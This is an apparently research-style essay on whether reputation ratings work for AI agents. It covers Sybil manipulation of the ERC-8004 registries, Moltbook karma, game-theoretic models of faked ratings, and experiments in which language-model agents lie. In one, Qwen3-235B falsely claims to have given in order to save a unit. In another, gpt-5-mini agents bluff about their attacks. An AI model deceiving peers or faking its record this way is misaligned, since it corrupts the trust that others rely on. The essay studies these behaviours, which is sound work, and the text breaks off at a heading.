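The ERC-8004 registries are the largest public record of agents' ratings in an open market with no central operator. They opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on all three up to 13 May. It counts 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings, and concludes that the ratings are not yet a sound basis for deciding which agents to trust.

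### How an agent gets a name and a score

To register an agent, its principal sends a transaction to the identity registry, which issues a token with the next free number. The token's owner can appoint operators to manage the agent. The token can point to a file that describes the agent and lists web addresses for reaching it, but the owner may leave the pointer empty. Registering requires the blockchain's transaction fee but no deposit or proof of identity.

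A rating is a number with up to two free-text tags for what it measures, such as "quality" or "uptime". Anyone with a wallet can submit one, even without having registered or dealt with the agent. The registry's only rule against self-rating is that a rating may not come from the address of the agent's owner or operator, which an owner can avoid by using a second wallet.

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required everyone to register, including raters, and an agent had to authorise each client to rate it. A later draft on Ethereum's site let unregistered clients give ratings but kept the authorisation, and included a warning that Sybil identities could still inflate scores. In the forum thread on *ERC-8004*, one group of developers then urged dropping the authorisation, arguing that it discouraged feedback without stopping Sybil identities. The live registry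 does not require authorisation.

Those developers were right that authorisation didn't prevent self-praise, since an owner can authorise its own second wallet as easily as a real customer. But it did stop strangers from rating an agent, and without it a rival can give a bad rating to an agent it has never dealt with.

### Registered agents and working ones

The table gives the main results from Xiong and colleagues.

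| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
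| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Few registered agents offer a service for hire. The figures of 3%, 4% and 15% may be too high, because they include any agent whose file lists a service, whether or not the service does what the file claims. On Ethereum, 53% of agents have no file, and principals registered almost half of all agents in batches of up to 182. On BSC, most agents have a valid file, but more than 49,000 of them use the same template, which describes a trading agent.

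The number of owners is also hard to interpret. The top 1% of wallets hold 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base, but some of these wallets belong to platforms that register agents for other people. One account on Base associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent tokens and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

Many ratings went to agents that would have been hard to hire. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no registration file at the end of the study. A customer could have found such an agent without the file, but thousands of customers are unlikely to have done so.

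### Ratings without customers

Reviewers can attach a file with proof of payment or a link to the task the agent performed, but hardly any did. Since this evidence is optional, reviewers who left it out may still have interacted with the agent, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments on Base.

They looked for transfers made through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web request, usually in the digital dollar USDC. Only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent anyone a transfer that could have been an x402 payment, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The test is lenient because it counts a payment to anyone, not just to the agent under review, but it misses customers who used a free service or paid from a different wallet. Such customers would have to be very common to account for the other 94.9% of ratings.

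Some ratings probably come from monitoring software. Common tags on Base include "trustscore" and "contractrisk", and many entries on Ethereum only record whether an agent could be reached. Automated checks like these can be accurate and useful even if the rater never bought anything from the agent. They are closer to records than to ratings, but the registry stores them in the same field as customers' opinions, so a plain average mixes the two.

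### How one rating moves an average

The registry's summary function returns an average over whichever reviewers the caller names, not an official score, and the standard warns against including everyone. The designers expected other services to work out which reviewers to count. According to Xiong and colleagues, those services do not exist yet.

A plain average of ratings can mislead even if nobody is cheating, because raters use the number for different things. Some entries on Base give an agent's revenue in dollars, with a median of about 1,660. An agent with one rating of 90 out of 100 and one revenue entry of 1,660 would average 875. Filtering by tag doesn't always help, because on Ethereum some raters use the tag "review" for scores out of 5 and others use it for scores out of 100.

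Even if all ratings used the same scale, an average would be easy to push up. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and customers look for a score of at least τ. If the highest possible rating is *v*, the number of top ratings needed to reach the threshold is

$$k=\left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau-m}{v-\tau}\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Take an agent with two ratings that average 86, a threshold of 90 and a maximum of 100. The formula gives 2 × 4/10 = 0.8, so one top rating is enough, and it lifts the average to 90.7. An agent with 100 ratings and the same average would need 40.

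Most agents have few ratings. Rated agents average 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 6.8 on BSC and 4.3 on Base. For tags that appear to use a 100-point scale, Xiong and colleagues used the formula to calculate how many top ratings an agent needs to reach 90. The median agent on each chain needs one, and between 68% and 88% of agents need five or fewer.

It takes even fewer ratings to ruin a high score. With a threshold of 90, one zero cancels nine top ratings, because a zero is 90 points below the threshold and a top rating is only 10 points above it. An agent with ten top ratings drops below 90 after two zeros.

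The live registry is even more fragile because it has no 100-point limit. It accepts positive or negative numbers of up to 38 digits, so a single rating can move any agent's average to any level. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

### The price of a good score

Submitting a rating costs only the transaction fee, with a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. The median agent needs one top rating to reach a score of 90, so faking that score has the same median cost. A manipulator with no spare wallet pays another small fee to fund a new one.

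On Base, Xiong and colleagues compared this cost with the payments agents had received. The median was $0.70, about 259 times the cost of the rating, and the mean was $16.74. These figures cover only agents with at least one payment that the researchers could attribute to them, not all registered agents. They also exclude payments through escrow and payments to wallets shared by several agents, so the agents covered may have earned more.

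The comparison is still rough, because a manipulator would gain the extra business that a better score attracts, not the agent's past income. The study did not test whether customers choose agents by their scores. If none do, a fake rating isn't worth even a quarter of a cent. But if customers do rely on the ratings, very little extra business would cover the cost of faking them, so ratings like these could not deter an agent from cheating.

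It is less clear why anyone would fake ratings in a market with so little money. Some of the activity may be meant to earn rewards from platforms rather than to attract customers. On BSC, 83.3% of the web services with usable descriptions advertise rewards and paid tasks. This is only weak evidence about motives, because the researchers did not link those services to the people who wrote the ratings.

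### Who counts as a coordinated reviewer

The table's shares of reviewers flagged as coordinated depend on how Xiong and colleagues grouped wallets. A new wallet on these blockchains normally needs some of the chain's own currency to pay transaction fees. The researchers looked up who first sent that currency to each reviewer, and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source. They also combined groups across chains when the source had the same address.

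A principal that runs fifty wallets may well fund them all from one place, and this method would catch it. But the method could also link strangers who use the same exchange. Exchanges usually send many customers' withdrawals from a few wallets, so two people who each withdraw currency to a new wallet can have the same first funder. The method excludes funders that are smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but exchange wallets are often ordinary wallets, and neither the paper nor its appendices describe any step to remove them. The risk may be greatest on BSC and Base, which grew out of the exchanges Binance and Coinbase.

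On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on the chain, and rated only 312 agents. They gave a score of exactly 70 in 73% of these ratings and wrote 6,295 of them in their busiest 24 hours. Even if every other flagged reviewer was independent, this group would still account for most BSC ratings.

The Ethereum figure is less certain. Flagged reviewers are 73.5% of all reviewers but wrote only 41.4% of the ratings, or about three each, while the others wrote about eleven each. Either a crowd of exchange customers or a set of disposable wallets could produce that pattern. Some reviewers clearly coordinated. For example, nine with a common funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents, almost always giving 100, but nine reviewers out of 618 are little evidence about the rest.

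The appendices describe an operator on Base who used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no further transactions. Independent customers are unlikely to behave this way. But these 800 ratings are less than 1% of the Base total. The grouping method would have missed them because it excludes contract funders, so it can miss coordinated reviewers as well as flag innocent ones.

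Ratings with proof of payment raise another doubt. On Base, 770 ratings came with such proof, and the method flagged 713 of them, or 92.6%, the same share as among ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs mean little, since the registry doesn't check them. But in their appendix they trace 668 of these ratings to real payments into one escrow account, which holds a customer's money until the job is done. So at least 611 of the flagged ratings must cite a real payment. Either some principals were hiring their own agents and losing only the fees, or the method flagged hundreds of ratings from paying customers, perhaps because a platform had funded all their wallets.

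The 90.6% figure for Base is therefore best treated as a rough estimate. Even without it, the scarcity of paying reviewers and the thousands of ratings for agents without files suggest that few ratings came from customers.

### What happens when the flagged ratings go

For agents that also had ratings from other reviewers, Xiong and colleagues recalculated the average without the flagged ones. On Ethereum, the scores of 164 agents fell by a median of 11.0 points. On BSC, the scores of 154 agents rose by a median of 9.1. On Base, the scores of 2,677 agents rose by a median of only 0.2 points but a mean of 5.2.

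The flagged reviewers on BSC were therefore mostly lowering these scores, which self-praise can't explain. Sabotage could explain it, but so could software that gives every agent the same rating. The largest group gave most agents a 70, which lowers the score of any agent that others rate above 70.

The Ethereum result looks more like deliberate inflation. Among rated agents, flagged reviewers had rated 81% of those with a valid file and a declared service, but only 4% of those whose file address did not work. Xiong and colleagues infer that manipulators target the agents that customers are most likely to choose. However, real customers would also rate agents that offer a service, and might well rate them highly, so the same pattern would appear if the method wrongly flagged exchange customers.

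Comparing an agent's scores across chains tests the ratings without grouping any wallets. If scores reflected how good an agent is, an agent registered on two chains should score similarly on both. For 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, the correlation between their scores was 0.05. For 28 agents on Ethereum and Base, it was 0.14. Neither differs significantly from zero. However, nearly all of the BSC scores were between 90 and 100, which leaves little variation to compare and weakens this evidence.

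Separate records for each chain also make identity resets easier. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for joining the records, points out that ERC-8004 has no way to bind an agent's identities across chains. An agent with a bad record on one chain can register on another without mentioning the first. Agents can declare their other registrations in their files, but only 629 of the 173,473 list more than one main chain.

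### Whether the raters are agents

Because any wallet can submit a rating, researchers have to infer who the raters are. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, analysed the Ethereum registry up to 9 June 2026. Ordinary wallets gave most of the ratings, and agents rarely rated other agents. About 95% of the agents had no raters, and only 35 had more than four.

An agent's software can sign transactions with an ordinary wallet, so an agent that rates others this way looks the same as a human customer. The later draft recommended that agents give ratings from their registered wallets but did not require it.

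In the replies, readers asked whether agents might be dealing with and judging each other off the blockchain, where the analysis would miss it. OB-David agreed that this was a serious limitation and added that high transaction fees may keep agents away from Ethereum. The analysis covers only Ethereum, which accounts for about 2% of the ratings that Xiong and colleagues counted.

The registries are hard to use for judging how language-model agents respond to ratings, because the data don't show which ratings a model wrote or whether any model read a rating before choosing a partner. The data support the view that free identities make ratings unreliable, but they don't show whether agents would sustain cooperation if ratings were reliable.

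### Where Moltbook's 17,000 owners come from

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, is another place where agents build public reputations. As on Reddit, agents vote on posts and earn a score called karma. It is widely reported that about 17,000 people run the site's more than 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Nolan (2026) reported the 17,000 in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) repeats both figures.

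Both cite the security firm Wiz, whose *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's database was open to anyone and that a table of owners in it had just over 17,000 entries. Dividing 1.5 million agents by 17,000 owners gives the 88. That figure is therefore an average per owner account, and one person could have several accounts.

The average is also a poor guide to the typical owner. The site placed no limit on how fast anyone could register agents, and Gal Nagli of Wiz told Nolan that he could have registered a million within minutes. A few owners may therefore account for most of the total. Most of the agents were inactive. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* found about 185,000 that had ever posted or commented, some 12% of those registered. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) put the number at 175,036 by 29 March. These counts work out at ten or eleven active agents per owner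 account, which is still enough for a principal to vote for itself.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four coordinating accounts had written 32% of all comments, sometimes less than a second apart. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform's operator intervened, which no one can do in an open registry.

Li also tried to tell autonomous agents from those that people were prompting. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, so an agent left to itself should post fairly regularly. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, while 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human involvement. This evidence is indirect, since agents can post irregularly for other reasons, and neither the content of the posts nor the owners' profiles matched the classification. But when a security shutdown forced owners to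 reconnect their agents by hand, 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours were irregular posters, which is consistent with people operating them.

The open database also exposed the secret key of every registered agent, so anyone who found the database could post as any of them, including one with a karma of more than 500,000. Wiz could still edit existing posts after the site's first repair, so other agents could have been voting on words the named author never wrote.

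### Hiring is not sharing

ERC-8004 ratings are meant to help customers choose whom to hire, and Moltbook's votes reward popular posts. The agents don't contribute to a common pool in either case, so neither record shows whether ratings keep agents from free-riding. There seems to be no public record of deployed language-model agents rating one another over shared computing power, bandwidth or data. Peer-to-peer networks have long tracked how much each computer does for the others, but those computers follow fixed rules and don't have to work out how much a good reputation would benefit them.

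The registries do have one shared resource, though: the stock of honest ratings. A customer who leaves an honest rating on Ethereum pays about 5 cents, and the benefit goes to whoever reads it later. The later draft on Ethereum's site calls reputation signals a "public good". Each customer does better by reading other people's ratings and writing none, while a principal that wants to promote its own agent has a private reason to pay the fee. These incentives should lead to few honest ratings and many self-interested ones. That fits what Xiong and colleagues found, although nobody knows how many satisfied or cheated customers stayed silent.

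## What false ratings do to cooperation

Faking a good score on the live registries costs a fraction of a cent. But a false score harms cooperation only if it leads an agent to pick a worse partner than it otherwise would have, and if bad partners then make contributing so unrewarding that others cut back or leave.

### When faking beats contributing

Suppose that players in the four-player game group only with others who have good ratings, and that a share *q* of the well-rated players are fakers, who contribute nothing and pay *f* tokens a round to keep up their rating. On average, 3*q* of a player's three partners are fakers. Each partner that does contribute is worth 8 tokens, so the expected payoffs are

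$$\text{contributor: } 32-24q \qquad\qquad \text{faker: } 44-24q-f$$

Fakers reduce another faker's earnings by as much as they reduce a contributor's, so *q* drops out of the comparison. An agent earns more by faking than by contributing whenever faking takes less than 12 tokens a round, whether fakers are rare or common.

| Share of fakers among the well-rated | Contributor | Faker, before the cost of faking | Playing alone |
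|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 44 | 20 |
| A quarter | 26 | 38 | 20 |
| Half | 20 | 32 | 20 |
| Three-quarters | 14 | 26 | 20 |

Contributing earns more than playing alone as long as fewer than half of the well-rated players are fakers, so contribution can persist even though the fakers benefit from what honest players put in. When a quarter are fakers, each contributor earns 6 fewer tokens a round than in a group with none.

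A selfish contributor who could fake a rating for less than 12 tokens would soon do so. The arrangement therefore lasts only if enough players refuse to fake or would have to pay more than 12 tokens to do it. If 30% of players can fake for less than that and the rest can't, contributors get 24.8 tokens each and have no better option. Free identities undermine even this, because one principal can send any number of well-rated names into separate groups. The share of fakers then depends on how many names dishonest principals register, not on how many such principals there are.

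People would probably stop contributing well before the halfway point. Most of the Nottingham students said they would match what others gave, so they would cut back while contributing was still better than playing alone.

The threat of exclusion can deter faking, but it weakens as fakers become more common. Suppose partners sometimes notice that a well-rated player has contributed nothing, and exclude that player permanently. With a 0.9 chance of another round, exclusion costs 108 tokens in expectation, so a one-in-nine chance of detection each round is enough to deter a player who can fake a rating for free. Membership is worth less when more of the members are fakers. If a quarter are, exclusion costs only 54 tokens, and the chance of detection has to be two in nine. If half are, a contributor loses nothing by being excluded, so even certain detection wouldn't make contributing the better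 choice. A faker who can return under a new name may lose little from exclusion however few fakers there are.

### People who could buy a better record

Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini (2016), in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure*, let people falsify their records in a laboratory experiment. In Lausanne, 140 students played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of 20. Each student started with four partners and made the same move towards every partner. Two cooperators got 7 points each, a defector whose partner cooperated got 10, and everyone else got nothing. Each round, players could cut a link and offer a new one. They saw only a score from 0 to 5 for each partner or potential partner, which was the number of times that person had cooperated in the last five rounds.

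Sixty of the students played with true scores. The other 80 could spend 4 points to raise their displayed score by one for a single round. They knew that others could do this, but not who had done it.

Cooperation was nearly the same in both versions, starting at about 60% and ending at about 50%. But the students who could buy points split into two types. About 60% of them bought less than half a point a round on average, and the researchers call these players reliable. The rest, the cheaters, mostly bought between half a point and two points a round, and they cooperated less. They tended to top up their score to about 3, which was enough to keep partners from leaving, and on screen they looked almost identical to the reliable players.

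Cheaters earned more than reliable players, even after paying for their points. The cheaters earned about as much as students did when nobody could cheat, so in effect the reliable players bore the loss. Earnings were more unequal with faking (a Gini index of 0.37, compared with 0.27 without it). Total earnings were somewhat lower with faking, but the difference is statistically significant only if each group's two games count as separate observations.

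A permanent defector gains from faking a score if it has more than four cooperating partners, because defecting earns 3 points per cooperating partner and raising a score from 0 to 3 costs 12 points. This assumes that a score of 3 attracts about as many partners as a score of 5. The number of links grew quickly in the experiment, while the cost of a false score stayed the same however many people saw it. A false rating in a public registry has the same advantage, since every potential customer can see it.

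The price also limits how far the experiment's results apply to those registries, where faking is nearly free. Cooperation survived at a price of 4 points, which Antonioni and colleagues chose as a middle value. In a pilot session with a price of 9, very few students bought false scores, and the researchers expected a very low price to make the scores almost useless.

Another reason for caution is that honest students in Lausanne lost nothing by keeping a partner they suspected. A cooperator who met a defector got nothing, the same as a player without a partner. In the public goods game, a contributor in a group of fakers ends up with less than the 20 tokens it would get alone, so honest players have a reason to leave that the students did not have.

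Lozano, Antonioni and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment*, simulated the same game with 500 and 1,000 agents over 100 rounds, and the results looked much like those from the laboratory. But they fixed the share of cheaters at one half, and payoffs had no effect on how their agents behaved, so we can't tell from the simulation whether honest players would eventually copy the cheaters who out-earn them. Developers who keep the agents that earn most, as in Vallinder and Hughes's simulation, would be copying cheaters.

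### Lies among language-model agents

Zhu and colleagues tested their gossip system, ALIGN, against three kinds of bad behaviour. In one test, a silent agent always refused to help, and the others helped it less and less. Because that agent was an ordinary free-rider with a true record, the test shows that gossip spreads but not that it resists lies.

The second test did involve lies. Two colluding agents always refused to give, praised each other, and falsely accused the other agents of refusing. Most models still did better than the pair, according to Zhu and colleagues, because capable agents checked the public messages against their own experience, discounted the invented accusations, and gave less to agents that repeatedly refused.

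An agent can check ratings against its own experience. If it gave and then reads that it refused, it knows the accuser lied. If a colluder refused to help it, it knows praise for that colluder is unreliable. Agents that have met neither party have to decide whom to believe, but a small group has few such agents.

This attack is weak compared with what free identities allow. If the test kept the main game's schedule of nine agents and 36 meetings, the two colluders wrote only eight of the 36 messages. They met each other once, with one as donor and the other as recipient, so only one of them could have received false praise from the other. On the same kind of schedule, a principal that added 27 false names to nine honest agents would write three-quarters of all messages, including most of the reports about each false name.

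The colluders also kept their names. ALIGN's agents have to help strangers in the first rounds for cooperation to start, and a free-rider that took a new name after each refusal would look just like one of those strangers. Agents might learn to distrust newcomers, which would put honest ones at a disadvantage, as Friedman and Resnick described, but none of the three tests covers this.

In the third test, donors could also report on themselves, truthfully or not, while recipients continued to post. The table compares how often donors gave in this version and in the main game.

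| Model | Gave, only recipients report | Gave, donors report too | Donors' reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% |

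The last three models failed. LLaMA 4 Maverick told the truth about as often as it gave, as it would if it always claimed to have given. Qwen3-235B never gave, and lied about it in nearly two-thirds of rounds. In one example, it expected the recipient to contradict it in public, but reasoned that later agents might not know which report to believe and that saving 1 unit was worth the risk. Its agents all reasoned in much this way, so none gave and they all earned nothing.

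So lies can destroy cooperation even if no one believes them. The donors only had to expect that they could get away with refusing to help, whether or not their false claims attracted any help.

Some of the drop may have come simply from changing the prompt, because these models' behavior was also unstable in other versions of the game. Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B also stopped giving entirely when Zhu and colleagues removed the step in which agents reflect on earlier rounds. LLaMA 4 Maverick gave 58% of the time when the prompt left out the summary of game theory, and every time without the reflection step.

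### False praise, slander and honest mistakes

ALIGN's agents sometimes posted false messages without being told to lie. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked a donor named Jack for cooperating after he had refused to give. In another, Qwen3-235B accused Jack of defecting and advised others not to help him, even though he had given. Neither recipient stood to gain from the falsehood, so these may well have been mistakes.

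For the incentive to contribute, it matters less whether a false rating is a lie or a mistake than whether it is too good or too bad. Let *p* be the chance that a free-rider gets a good rating anyway, and *s* the chance that a contributor gets a bad one. Suppose that nearly everyone in the four-player game contributes, that a bad rating shuts a player out for two rounds, and that the chance of another round is 0.9. Free-riding then gains 12 tokens at once and raises the chance of exclusion from *s* to 1 − *p*. It doesn't pay if

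$$0.9\,(1-p-s)\,D \ge 12, \qquad D=\frac{22.8}{1+1.71\,s}$$

where *D* is how much more a player in good standing can expect than one who has just received a bad rating.

Contributing stops being worthwhile once about 41% of free-riders get good ratings, if contributors never get bad ones. Undeserved bad ratings have the same effect at a lower rate, once contributors get them about 21% of the time, if free-riders never get good ones. Both errors make a player's rating depend less on whether it contributes. Undeserved bad ratings also make a good rating less valuable, because a contributor may lose it at any time.

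Deliberately false ratings can distort an agent's reputation for longer than honest mistakes do. Honest mistakes fall on agents more or less at random, and later accurate ratings tend to outweigh them, but a manipulator can pick its target and keep adding false ratings, for instance against the rival that customers would otherwise choose.

### When one bad rating stops the whole group

The damage from slander also depends on whether players can choose their partners. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled public goods games with randomly chosen groups, so nobody could exclude anyone. They looked for combinations of a strategy and a rule for judging others that sustain cooperation and that free-riders cannot invade. In three-player games, they found 656 when contributions were multiplied by 2. Only 128 remained when the multiplier was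 1.1, where contributing gains the group very little.

Those 128 share a principle that the researchers summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player contributes if all the others have good reputations. If exactly one has a bad reputation, a player in good standing contributes nothing and keeps its good reputation. If players kept contributing until several others had bad reputations, the first free-rider would profit.

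Because of this strictness, a false accusation greatly reduces the group's total. If one of four contributors in the four-player game has an undeserved bad rating, the other three follow the principle and hold back their tokens. The accused player contributes to restore its standing and gets 8 tokens, while the others get 28 each. The group's total falls from 128 tokens to 92. If instead one of the four is a free-rider with an undeserved good rating, the others contribute as usual and the total is 116.

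With partner choice, the same accusation does less harm. The other three players can exclude the accused player and still get 32 tokens each, so only the accused player loses, by 12 tokens a round. However, that loss may last much longer than it would without partner choice.

Wei and colleagues also varied the rate of each kind of error. Reducing either undeserved bad ratings or accidental failures to contribute raised many combinations to the highest level of cooperation. Reducing undeserved good ratings only added combinations that sustain little cooperation. This agrees with the calculation above, in which contributors can tolerate about twice as much false praise as slander.

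Under 12 of the 128 combinations, if the share of players in good standing falls below a tipping point, nearly everyone ends up with a bad reputation and keeps it. The rules in these combinations make it hard for a player with a bad reputation to recover when there are few good players around. This doesn't happen in two-player models, where an occasional undeserved good rating is enough to start a recovery. A short campaign of slander could do permanent damage in a group that uses one of the 12 combinations. A designer can avoid these combinations by ensuring that contributing restores a player's standing.

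Wei and colleagues also examined the rules that language models apply in such groups. When the models had more social information, they were more inclined to punish others by not contributing, but they did not follow the whole principle.

### Raters that judge the same act differently

In these models everyone shares one opinion of each player, even if that opinion is wrong. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) also assumes shared opinions and identifies exactly which rules remain stable despite errors. The problem is harder when agents keep private opinions, as RepuNet's agents do.

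Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues tested the eight strategies known to sustain cooperation when reputations are public (*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, 2018). When players sometimes misperceived what others had done, most of the eight were no longer stable. Even when one did become established, cooperation could drop considerably if errors were common.

*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how disagreements of this kind spread. Suppose no agent lies, but one misreads a gift, wrongly marks the giver as a free-rider, and then refuses to help it. Everyone else still thinks well of the giver, so they consider the refusal unjustified and mark down the agent that made the mistake. That agent and the others now disagree about both it and the giver, so they will also disagree when they judge how others treat either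 one.

Language models can also disagree about how to judge an act that they all see correctly. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person. Nearly all the models agreed that it is good to help a person with a good reputation and bad to refuse. They disagreed about how to treat people with bad reputations. The table shows the four standard rules for that case and how much cooperation each produced in a simulated population where everyone shared the same opinions and the person helped gained five times what the helper gave up.

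| Rule | Helping someone with a bad reputation is | Refusing them is | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| Image scoring | good | bad | 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Most of the models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions were generally closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Nearly all the models also changed their verdicts depending on the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested, though the setting had a larger effect.

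The rules ranked differently when opinions were private. Of the rules shown for that case, Llama 3.3 70B's had produced the most cooperation when opinions were public, but it produced almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, still produced a moderate amount. Under stern judging, if two raters disagree about a recipient, one of them will disapprove of the donor whatever the donor does, so each disagreement creates another. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so disagreements about the recipient can't spread.

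The simulated people had adopted the models' rules, but AI agents that rate one another would face the same difficulty. If raters in a market run different models, they could produce many contradictory ratings of the same honest refusal. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* also tested four of the models with an added instruction to maximise cooperation. All four moved towards image scoring, which works well when opinions are private but poorly when everyone shares a public score.

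Hilbe's team had some early numerical evidence that communication between raters reduces errors and raises cooperation, according to *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018). In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) propose recording reputations as scores on a scale instead of as good or bad. A single misjudgement can then lower an agent's score without making the rater consider that agent a free-rider.

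A shared public score prevents disagreements between agents, but one false rating misleads all of them at once. Private opinions are harder to manipulate but more prone to error. ALIGN's agents partly combined the two approaches, because they all read the same messages and each checked them against its own memory.

### Agents that lie about their plans

Lying need not ruin a shared resource if an accurate record of who lies is available. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) put 20 gpt-5-mini agents into a game of industry and war. Each agent builds factories and weapons and can attack neighbours to seize their factories. Polluting factories and excess weapons use up a shared biosphere, and if it runs out, everyone loses.

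In some versions, agents announced whom they would attack next, and the software compared each announcement with what the agent then did. Agents made false announcements even when the prompt didn't say they were allowed to lie. Explicit permission increased bluffs and diversions more than direct betrayals. In other versions, each agent also saw how often its neighbours' past announcements had been true. The table shows how much of the biosphere was left at the end.

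| | No record of honesty | Record of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| No permission to lie | 40% | 54% |
| Permission to lie | 46% | 61% |

The record preserved more of the biosphere whether or not agents were allowed to lie. The share of runs in which everyone lost fell from 13% to zero, but the number of attacks hardly changed. Allowing agents to lie also preserved more of the biosphere and let more agents survive, though it is unclear why.

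These percentages are rough. Bhandary and colleagues report that an average of 42% of the biosphere was left in the versions with announcements, but the four figures in the table average about 50%. The agents also believed that green industry could restore the biosphere, because the researchers had told them so, but it could not. In a separate test, showing agents how much of the biosphere was left reduced both depletion and lying.

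The agents in this game lied about their intentions, but the software kept the record of their honesty, and no agent could falsify it. The record also covered truthfulness about attacks, not contributions to the biosphere. The game is therefore evidence for using true records among agents that lie, but it doesn't show what happens when the records are false.

### From a false score to a lost contribution

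No study seems to have traced how manipulated ratings reduce contributions in a live agent market. Xiong and colleagues showed how easily a manipulator can change an agent's score, but not whether any customer chose the agent because of the changed score. To trace the full effect, a study would need to record which scores each customer saw, which agent it hired and whether the work was good. It would also need to track whether honest agents that lost business lowered their quality, left the market or started buying ratings themselves.

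Researchers could test much of this before evidence comes from any market by running the public goods game with language-model agents that choose their partners by rating. They could vary the price of a false rating from zero to more than 12 tokens and let agents switch between contributing and faking ratings. The Lausanne experiment was similar but used people and a single price, and ALIGN tested lies among agents that could not choose their partners.

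## The case that ratings can be made costly to fake

An open market can withstand false ratings even if anyone can create a thousand names, provided that a name has no influence until its owner has given something up for it. Influence would have to come from something a principal can't produce alone, such as money paid to strangers or work done for them. If a free-rider has to give up more for that influence than it would by contributing (12 tokens a round in the four-player game), it would do better to contribute than to fake a good rating, even if names are free.

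### Following the buyer's own money

*Anduin*, by researchers at Circle, the company that issues the digital dollar USDC, develops this idea in the most detail. Its method needs only the public record of who paid whom through x402, not ratings. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, had already proposed treating x402 payments as endorsements that count for more when the payer has a good reputation. Their method needs an initial set of reputations, whereas *Anduin* starts from the payments of the buyer looking for a provider.

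1. The buyer's known providers are those it has paid in the last 90 days.
2. Its co-users are the other buyers who have paid at least one of those providers.
3. The candidates are providers that co-users have paid and the buyer has not.
4. Each candidate gets a score based on how much money links it to the buyer through these steps.

The researchers tried three ways of calculating the score. Suppose the buyer has paid a known provider $4. One co-user has paid $8 each to that provider and a candidate, and another has paid them $1 each.

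- The flow score treats payments as pipes, like the max-flow method described earlier. Everything has to pass through the buyer's own $4 pipe, so the candidate scores 4.
- The summed score gives each co-user its own copy of the buyer's pipe. The larger co-user adds 4 and the smaller one adds 1, so the candidate scores 5.
- The amplified score also widens the buyer's pipe to $8, because two co-users lead to the candidate, but it lets them share that width as needed. The larger co-user can carry all of it, so the candidate scores 8.

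To raise its own provider's score, a manipulator can create false buyers that pay that provider. This costs only transaction fees because the money moves between the manipulator's own wallets. But false buyers count as co-users only if they also pay a provider that the real buyer knows, and that money goes to someone else. Every route from the real buyer to the manipulator's provider runs through one of those payments, so their total limits the score. If the false buyers have spent $100 at the known providers, the score can't exceed 100, even if the $100 is split among a thousand false buyers.

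This limit holds for all three scores. The flow score also can't exceed what the buyer has spent at its known providers.

### What it costs to reach first place

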